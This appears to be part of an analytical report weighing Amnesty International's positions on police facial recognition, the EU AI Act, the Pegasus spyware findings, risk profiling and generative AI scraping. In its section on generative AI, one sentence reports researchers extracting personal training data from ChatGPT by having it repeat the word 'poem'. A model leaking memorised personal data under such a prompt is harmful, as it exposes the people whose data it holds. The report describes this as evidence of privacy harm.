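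### What the EU banned

The EU's AI Act comes closer to Amnesty's demands, since its Article 5 bans some uses of AI, including some by police. In November 2021 Amnesty joined more than 100 organisations in a statement on what the law should contain. Amnesty International's *Recommendations to the Parliamentary Assembly and Committee of Ministers* (2024), about a separate treaty on AI, sets out a similar list of bans. The table compares the main demands with the final law.

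| Use of AI | What Amnesty and its allies wanted | What the Act does |
|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | A complete ban | Bans it, with exceptions for finding certain victims and missing people, preventing terrorism or an imminent threat to life, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes |
| Facial recognition on recordings | A ban in public places | Allows it as a "high-risk" use, usually with authorisation within 48 hours |
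| Predicting crime | A ban covering both people and places | Bans predictions about a person that rest solely on profiling or personality traits; allows predictions about places |
| Social scoring | A ban | Bans it for public and private bodies where the score leads to unrelated or disproportionate harm |
| Profiling and risk assessment of migrants | A ban on tools that violate migrants' rights | Mostly allows them as high-risk uses |
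| Export | A ban on exporting mass surveillance technology | Does not stop EU companies from exporting systems that the Act bans at home |

Live recognition is more restricted than the list of exceptions suggests. A country must first pass its own law permitting it, and police then need approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start first and request approval within 24 hours. EU law leaves a larger gap for recognition from recordings. Police need no authorisation to make a first identification of a suspect from a recording if they have objective facts linked to the crime. Most of the NYPD searches that Amnesty complains about also used recordings.

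Amnesty's influence on the Act is hard to separate from that of others. The European Commission's first draft, published in April 2021, seven months before the joint statement, already banned live recognition by police, with similar exceptions. The EU's data protection authorities called for a complete ban that June. Lawmakers later added the partial ban on predicting crime, and bans on building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images and on reading emotions at work and school. The coalition probably helped bring about these additions. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban live recognition in public places without exceptions, but national governments insisted on the exceptions and Parliament accepted them that December.

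The case for the exceptions is that a complete ban would stop police from using the technology even to find a kidnapped child or a terrorist on the way to an attack. The Act's preamble describes the exceptions as situations where a substantial public interest outweighs the risks. Amnesty replied that by failing to ban public mass surveillance, the EU had set a devastating precedent for the world. It worries that once police have installed the cameras and software for rare emergencies, they can use them for much else. That fear is reasonable, but Amnesty gives little credit to a law that still forbids most live use of facial recognition by police.

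The bans took effect in February 2025. That March, Hungary's parliament passed a law allowing police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned Pride marches, which campaigners said would breach the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026, by up to 16 months. The proposal would not change the bans on police use, but it would postpone safeguards for uses that Amnesty had failed to get banned, including searches of recordings and many migration tools.

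### Britain and the case for minimum limits

The AI Act does not bind police in Great Britain, where live facial recognition is spreading. The Metropolitan Police recorded 962 arrests linked to it between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025). A pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, then led to 173 arrests in about six months, including suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that crime in the area fell by 10.5% on the previous year. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but the fall in crime is weaker evidence that they reduce crime, because the government gives no comparison with similar areas without cameras.

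Gikay (2026), in a response to the government's consultation published by Brunel University, argues that under the bans campaigners wanted, police would not have made these arrests, gained experience of using the technology safely or had two independent audits for bias. But a UK parliamentary committee has repeated, in a letter, Liberty's warning that at certain settings the software police use is 100 times more likely to produce a false match for Asian faces than for white ones. The Home Office says it has tested a new algorithm for searching recordings, found it free of bias and will offer it to forces from 2027.

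In June 2026 a group of British organisations proposed limits on facial recognition for the government's planned law. Big Brother Watch's *Joint statement on facial recognition technology* (2026) would ban live recognition except to prevent terrorism or an imminent threat to life, to search for certain victims and missing people, and to find adults suspected of serious crimes. A court or independent body would have to approve each deployment, and police would need grounds to believe that everyone on the watchlist would be there. The signatories describe the limits as comparable to European law, but some are stricter. The AI Act's exception for suspects covers listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years, whereas the British groups would require that the suspect could reasonably expect a sentence that long. They would apply the same threshold to searches of recordings and stop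 police from searching passport and driving licence photographs.

Amnesty is not among the 11 organisations named on the statement. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) counts 12 signatories, but it would be surprising if Amnesty were the twelfth, because in March 2026 it told Police Scotland to abandon its plans for live facial recognition altogether. Amnesty International UK's *Scotland* calls the technology "incompatible" with Scotland's human rights obligations. In 2024 Amnesty had also signed a letter to the Prime Minister opposing the expansion of police use (Article 19's *Joint letter to Keir Starmer re expansion of facial recognition technology*, 2024).

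For the groups that signed, the statement is more a compromise than a change of mind. They call their proposals "pragmatic" and say that many of them still consider the technology an unacceptable risk in many contexts. They had never all agreed on a permanent ban. The Independent reported in 2023 that 31 groups, including Amnesty and Liberty, had backed a halt to live recognition while stating that they had "differing views" about it. In February 2026, Liberty told the government that it supported a model similar to the AI Act, while Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* warned that the Act's safeguards were vague and easy to get around. Both groups signed the statement in June. In August, five of the June signatories joined a call for Nottinghamshire's force to halt its planned introduction of live recognition (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society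 Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*).

On 4 November 2026 the government announced plans that include a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a police force from using the technology, and a rule that police may use it only where they believe wanted people could be present. Both resemble requests in the June statement. The announcement mentions neither independent approval before each deployment nor a minimum seriousness of offence, the two limits that would most restrict routine use. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the government's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but asked what the tests of necessity and proportionality would be. The bill had not yet reached Parliament when he published the statement on 17 November. Three days later Big Brother Watch (2026) reported that 100 Metropolitan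 Police officers were trialling handheld facial recognition on London's streets.

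## Objections to Amnesty's methods, choice of targets and framing

The Metropolitan Police and Denmark's benefits authority defended the systems Amnesty criticised. Other objections concern Amnesty's conduct, its choice of targets and the much broader bans it has called for since May 2026.

### The Colombia images

In spring 2023 Amnesty's Norwegian branch marked two years since mass protests in Colombia by posting three AI-generated pictures of police abuses. Gizmodo describes them as showing a crowd of police in armour, an officer with a red patch on his face, and police hauling a protester away. Each carried a small note that it was made with AI. The pictures also ran on Amnesty's Instagram account, which had over a million followers, according to Irish Legal News' *Amnesty criticised over use of AI-generated images*.

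Amnesty told Gizmodo that it wanted to show the events without endangering anyone who was there. Many protesters had covered their faces for fear of reprisals, and the authorities were still pursuing some of those who had not. Amnesty also said that many of the abuses happened in the dark, after the security forces had cut the electricity. It said it had consulted partner organisations in Colombia.

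Sam Gregory, who leads WITNESS, a network that helps people use video to document abuses, thought Amnesty's AI-generated pictures did more harm than good. Governments already dismiss genuine footage as fake, leaving activists to prove it is real. Gregory feared that a large organisation using synthetic pictures would make this worse for small local groups. TechSpot reported that Juancho Torres, a photojournalist in Bogotá, called the images an insult to photographers who risk their safety to cover protests.

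Amnesty had good reason not to publish protesters' faces, but protecting them is a weak justification for using AI. Two of the three pictures were of police, and Amnesty could have hidden the protester in the third by blurring a photograph or commissioning a drawing. Because the pictures were labelled, any charge of deception is largely unfounded. Gregory worried that synthetic pictures from a human rights group would help governments cast doubt on real ones, and labelling does not resolve that concern.

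Amnesty took down the AI-generated protest images. Its Americas director, Erika Guevara Rosas, said Amnesty took the criticism seriously but did not want it to "distract from the core message". *Amnesty International Slammed Over AI Protest Images* (Pontone, 2023) reported this as an apology, which is a generous reading of her statement. At the time, Amnesty had no policy for or against AI-generated images. It used the images as illustrations in its publicity, not as evidence in an investigation, so we can infer little from this lapse of judgement about the reliability of its research.

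### Facebook and NSO Group

In *Surveillance Giants* (2019), Amnesty argued that Facebook and Google's business model of collecting user data and selling targeted advertising is incompatible with the right to privacy. Facebook disagreed in a letter that Amnesty published with the report, saying that people choose to use its services and accept its disclosed data practices, whereas government surveillance is involuntary. A Facebook spokesperson also pointed out that Amnesty itself advertised on the platform to find supporters and raise money.

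Amnesty answered that the choice is hardly free when a few companies control services that people need for work, news and political organising. The remark about its advertising is embarrassing but does not rebut this. If anything, Amnesty's advertising on Facebook despite its objections illustrates the dependence it describes. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union took a middle position in a case between Meta, Facebook's parent company, and Germany's competition authority. It held that users can validly consent to a dominant company's use of their data, but that the company's dominance matters in deciding whether they consented freely. The court was interpreting EU data protection law and did not decide whether the business model as a whole violates human rights.

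Amnesty's dispute with NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells the spyware Pegasus to governments, was about facts. Pegasus, which is not an AI system, can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. In July 2021 the journalism non-profit Forbidden Stories and its media partners began publishing the Pegasus Project, which drew on a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers. They believed NSO's clients had selected the numbers as of interest. Amnesty's Security Lab did the technical work, examining 67 phones and finding signs of infection or attempted infection on 37.

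NSO called the reporting a collection of wrong assumptions and uncorroborated theories. It denied that the phone numbers were a list of Pegasus targets and suggested they could have come from routine lookups of phone network data.

The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, checked Amnesty's forensic method in *Independent Peer Review of Amnesty International's Forensic Methods for Identifying Pegasus Spyware* (2021). Using backups of several phones, it confirmed that Amnesty had correctly identified Pegasus in four of them, and it judged the method sound. The Citizen Lab had investigated NSO for years and was hardly neutral about spyware, but it wasn't told whose phones it was examining, and Amnesty published its method and software so that anyone could repeat the analysis.

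This is good evidence against NSO's denial about the phones, but it does not settle the argument about the list, because the Citizen Lab did not review the list and the project never revealed where the list came from. A number's presence on the list did not prove that anyone had hacked the phone.

### Does Amnesty single out some states?

In *Automated Apartheid* (2023), Amnesty said that the Israeli military used a facial recognition system called Red Wolf at checkpoints in Hebron to scan Palestinians without their consent and help determine whether they could pass. The military told the New York Times that it carried out necessary security operations while trying to limit the harm to Palestinians' daily lives. It said it could not discuss its capabilities, and so did not address Amnesty's account of Red Wolf.

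In February 2022, Yair Lapid, then Israel's foreign minister, accused Amnesty of selectivity in response to a report that accused Israel of apartheid. Amnesty's later report on facial recognition drew on that report's legal framework. Lapid said that Amnesty did not call Syria or Iran apartheid states, and that it would not have accused Israel if Israel were not a Jewish state. But Amnesty had accused Myanmar of apartheid in 2017 over its treatment of the Rohingya. Apartheid also has a specific legal meaning, the systematic domination of one racial group by another, so a government can kill more people than Israel's does without practising it.

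India's government made a similar complaint about the Pegasus Project. Information technology minister Ashwini Vaishnaw told parliament in July 2021 that the reports seemed intended to malign Indian democracy, and that their appearance the day before the session opened was no coincidence. The timing may have been deliberate, but that does not affect whether the phones were infected. A committee appointed by India's Supreme Court later found malware on five of the 29 phones it examined, but could not establish that it was Pegasus. The chief justice said the government had not cooperated.

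The countries in Amnesty's work on public algorithms do not fit either government's complaint. *Automating Suspicion* (2026), the report behind Amnesty International's call to ban risk profiling, has case studies from Australia, Chile, Colombia, Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Six of the nine are in Western Europe and none is a dictatorship, so any selectivity here would be against rich democracies.

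Differences in access to records explain much of the imbalance in Amnesty's choice of targets. Amnesty got the New York police records through a freedom of information law and a lawsuit, and much of what the public knows about France's scoring model comes from papers filed in court. Nobody can get records about policing in Xinjiang that way, so Amnesty's 2021 report on the region, which covers mass surveillance of Uyghurs, relied heavily on accounts from people who had left. Amnesty has also investigated surveillance in Serbia and Pakistan, but it had less chance to examine how official algorithms work there. Its reliance on national sections adds to the imbalance.

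Limited access to government records is a weaker excuse for the literature review in *Automating Suspicion*, which did not depend on them. Amnesty International acknowledges that the nine academics it approached and the seven who reviewed the text all came from the Global North. That is a weakness in a report that addresses its recommendations to every state.

### The case against generative AI

Amnesty International's *Unlawful by design* (2026) calls for a ban on "standalone" generative AI systems built through unlawful web scraping. Scraping means using software to copy data from websites in bulk. The briefing, also circulated as *Violations in the Shell*, covers the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, so the ban could remove most of the best-known chatbots and image generators.

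Amnesty bases its argument on Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. UN bodies have said that publicly shared information still has this protection. Interference is permissible only if a clear law provides for it and it is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Amnesty argues that large-scale scraping inevitably collects personal data without people's knowledge or consent, and that indiscriminate collection can never be proportionate. It compares the practice to building the image databases that facial recognition depends on.

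The argument is strongest on consent. Few people who posted a photograph in 2012 expected a company to train a model on it, and Amnesty International points out that opting out does not remove data that developers have already scraped. The harm can also go beyond copying. In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce personal data from its training set by telling it to repeat the word "poem".

The further claim that this is "unlawful" is less secure. The Covenant binds states, while the UN principles that Amnesty applies to companies set out a responsibility but are not binding law. EU data protection law does bind companies, but it lets them use personal data without consent on other grounds, such as a legitimate interest that people's rights do not outweigh. In December 2024 the EU's data protection authorities said that developers might be able to rely on this ground to train AI, depending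 on the case. A German appeal court went further in May 2025, refusing in urgent proceedings to stop Meta from training AI on its users' public posts. That case was about Meta's own platforms, and scraping other people's websites may be harder to justify.

No court appears to have accepted Amnesty's central claim, that training on scraped data makes a whole class of AI systems incompatible with human rights law. The official actions that Amnesty cites do not establish it. Italy's regulator accused OpenAI of breaching data protection law in January 2024, and Poland's opened an investigation, but neither step is a court ruling. A Munich court did rule against OpenAI, but for infringing the copyright in song lyrics. Amnesty is also more cautious in parts of the briefing than in its title, concluding that many design features "appear incompatible with aspects" of human rights law.

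Amnesty asked ten companies to respond before it published. Google, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Stability AI and VMware did not reply. Meta said it lacked the time for a detailed answer and sent links to its policies and human rights reports. Microsoft and Amazon, which Amnesty had asked about environmental harm, described human rights assessments and plans to become "water positive" by 2030. Intel said it may not control every use of its products. These replies mostly describe policies, and Amnesty had reason to find them inadequate.

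Amnesty International did not adequately answer OpenAI's reply. OpenAI said it had taken steps to "limit the processing of personal information during training", for example by leaving out sources that collect large amounts of personal data. Amnesty responded that it had not verified this claim and that the claim did not directly affect its findings. But Amnesty defines unlawful scraping as bulk collection "without protection against non-consensual collection of personal data", so whether the ban would apply to ChatGPT depends largely on whether OpenAI's filters work.

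The word "standalone" causes another difficulty. Amnesty excludes products in which generative AI is an added feature, such as word processors, so a government could ban a chatbot while the same model kept working inside office software. The small language models Amnesty suggests as an alternative may not solve the privacy problem either, because developers often train them on scraped text or on the output of larger models. Rules on what data developers may collect, how they must filter it and what they must disclose would address that problem more directly than a ban based on how a company packages its product. Amnesty also asks for some of these rules.

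### Would testing or human review be enough?

Amnesty's June 2026 call to ban risk profiling draws on much more of its own research. The ban would cover policing, migration and social security. It would apply to simple rules as well as machine learning, to predictions about places as well as people, and to systems where a human makes the final decision.

Amnesty International argues that risk profiling treats people differently, and that apparently neutral data will reproduce differences of race, sex or disability because past discrimination has shaped where people live, what they earn and how often the police stop them. Such treatment, it says, is discriminatory unless it has a reasonable and objective justification. Amnesty accepts that reducing crime and fraud is a legitimate aim, but argues that the predictions are too unreliable, and the harm to those selected too great, for profiling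 to be proportionate.

The obvious alternative is to test each system and correct or withdraw the bad ones. Amnesty replies that removing a sensitive characteristic achieves little when other variables are proxies for it, and that a model can pass a fairness test while predicting the wrong thing, such as honest mistakes instead of fraud. It also warns of feedback loops. If an agency checks everyone with high healthcare costs, it will find more violations among chronically ill people, and its records will then seem to confirm that these people are a risk.

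These are serious problems, but Amnesty overstates how general they are. France's family benefits agency builds its model from randomly chosen files, which removes this particular loop, although Amnesty also objects to treating random samples as ground truth. Amnesty says that a correlation should be presumed spurious until that has been rigorously ruled out, but a correlation can be useful for choosing whom to check without being causal, as a falling barometer is useful for predicting rain. Amnesty International's *Global* (2026), the press release for the report, describes the tools as "consistently inaccurate", whereas the report's summary calls their effectiveness "at best, subject to debate". Amnesty surveyed 133 peer-reviewed publications, which can show that prediction is difficult without showing that every system fails.

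Amnesty has a better answer to those who cite human review as a safeguard. The system has already singled a person out before an official looks at the file, and the investigation itself can do harm, as it did in Sweden. Officials may also defer to the score or lack the time to question it. The 2023 EU judgment on credit scoring, which the French claimants cite, supports Amnesty's argument where officials rely heavily on a score. But EU law still permits automated decisions under certain conditions, so the judgment supports stricter safeguards more clearly than a ban.

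No court seems to have held, as Amnesty does, that risk profiling in these fields is always discriminatory. A Dutch court came close to this question in 2020, when it struck down the law behind SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud. It found the system too opaque, with too few safeguards, to justify the intrusion into private life, but it accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud. The French claimants could win their case without a ruling that such profiling is always discriminatory.

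The proposed ban may also cover tools that protect people. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate how likely a woman who has reported a violent partner is to be attacked again, and to decide what protection she needs. Amnesty would prohibit police from assessing anyone's likelihood of reoffending, which appears to include this use of VioGén. There is also some tension in Amnesty's advice on welfare. It wants investigations to be based only on concrete evidence about an individual, yet it recommends random sampling, which selects people without any evidence against them. These recommendations are compatible only if a random check is much milder than an investigation.

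Neither of Amnesty's 2026 proposals seems to have drawn a detailed published rebuttal. The Freelance, a newsletter for freelance journalists, warmly recommended the generative AI briefing in *Amnesty International denounces ‘AI’ breaches of human rights*. The case for regulation has to come from sources that were not responding to Amnesty, such as *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. The committee shares many of Amnesty's concerns, including the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities. But it also sees real human rights benefits in AI, and puts much of the blame on patchy law, the lack of a single coordinating regulator, and developers' freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

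Regulation of this kind would be enough for systems whose errors someone can find and fix. It would not settle the question in the French lawsuit of whether even an accurate model may concentrate checks on poorer families, because better testing can measure that burden but cannot determine whether it is fair.

### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Amnesty has also objected to how governments talk about AI. In November 2023 Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 governments signed a declaration on the technology's risks. In the PoliticsHome article *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*, David Nolan and Hajira Maryam of Amnesty's Algorithmic Accountability Lab complained that a "Terminator-style rise of machines" had dominated the discussion at the expense of people already harmed by welfare algorithms and facial recognition. They wrote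 that no human rights groups were in the room, while the industry was heavily represented. They wanted binding law and feared that Britain's new AI Safety Institute would focus on the long-term risks of the most advanced models.

People who put catastrophic risk first generally reply that governments can address both it and present harms. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement in May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, said that societies can manage several risks at once, and that it would be reckless to ignore present harms or to attend only to them. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this argument in survey experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about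 it but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

That is good evidence about public opinion, but Amnesty was mainly worried about officials, whose time and budgets are limited. Later events partly support that worry. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This shows that the government gave discrimination a low priority, but it might have done so even without the warnings about extinction.

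Nolan and Maryam's argument is weaker when they treat catastrophic risk as an industry narrative. Companies may well find distant dangers more convenient to discuss than current complaints, but that doesn't affect whether the dangers are real, and many researchers who warn of them work outside the industry. The two camps also want some of the same measures. Binding duties on developers, outside scrutiny and assessments before release would help a regulator deal with both discriminatory and dangerous systems.
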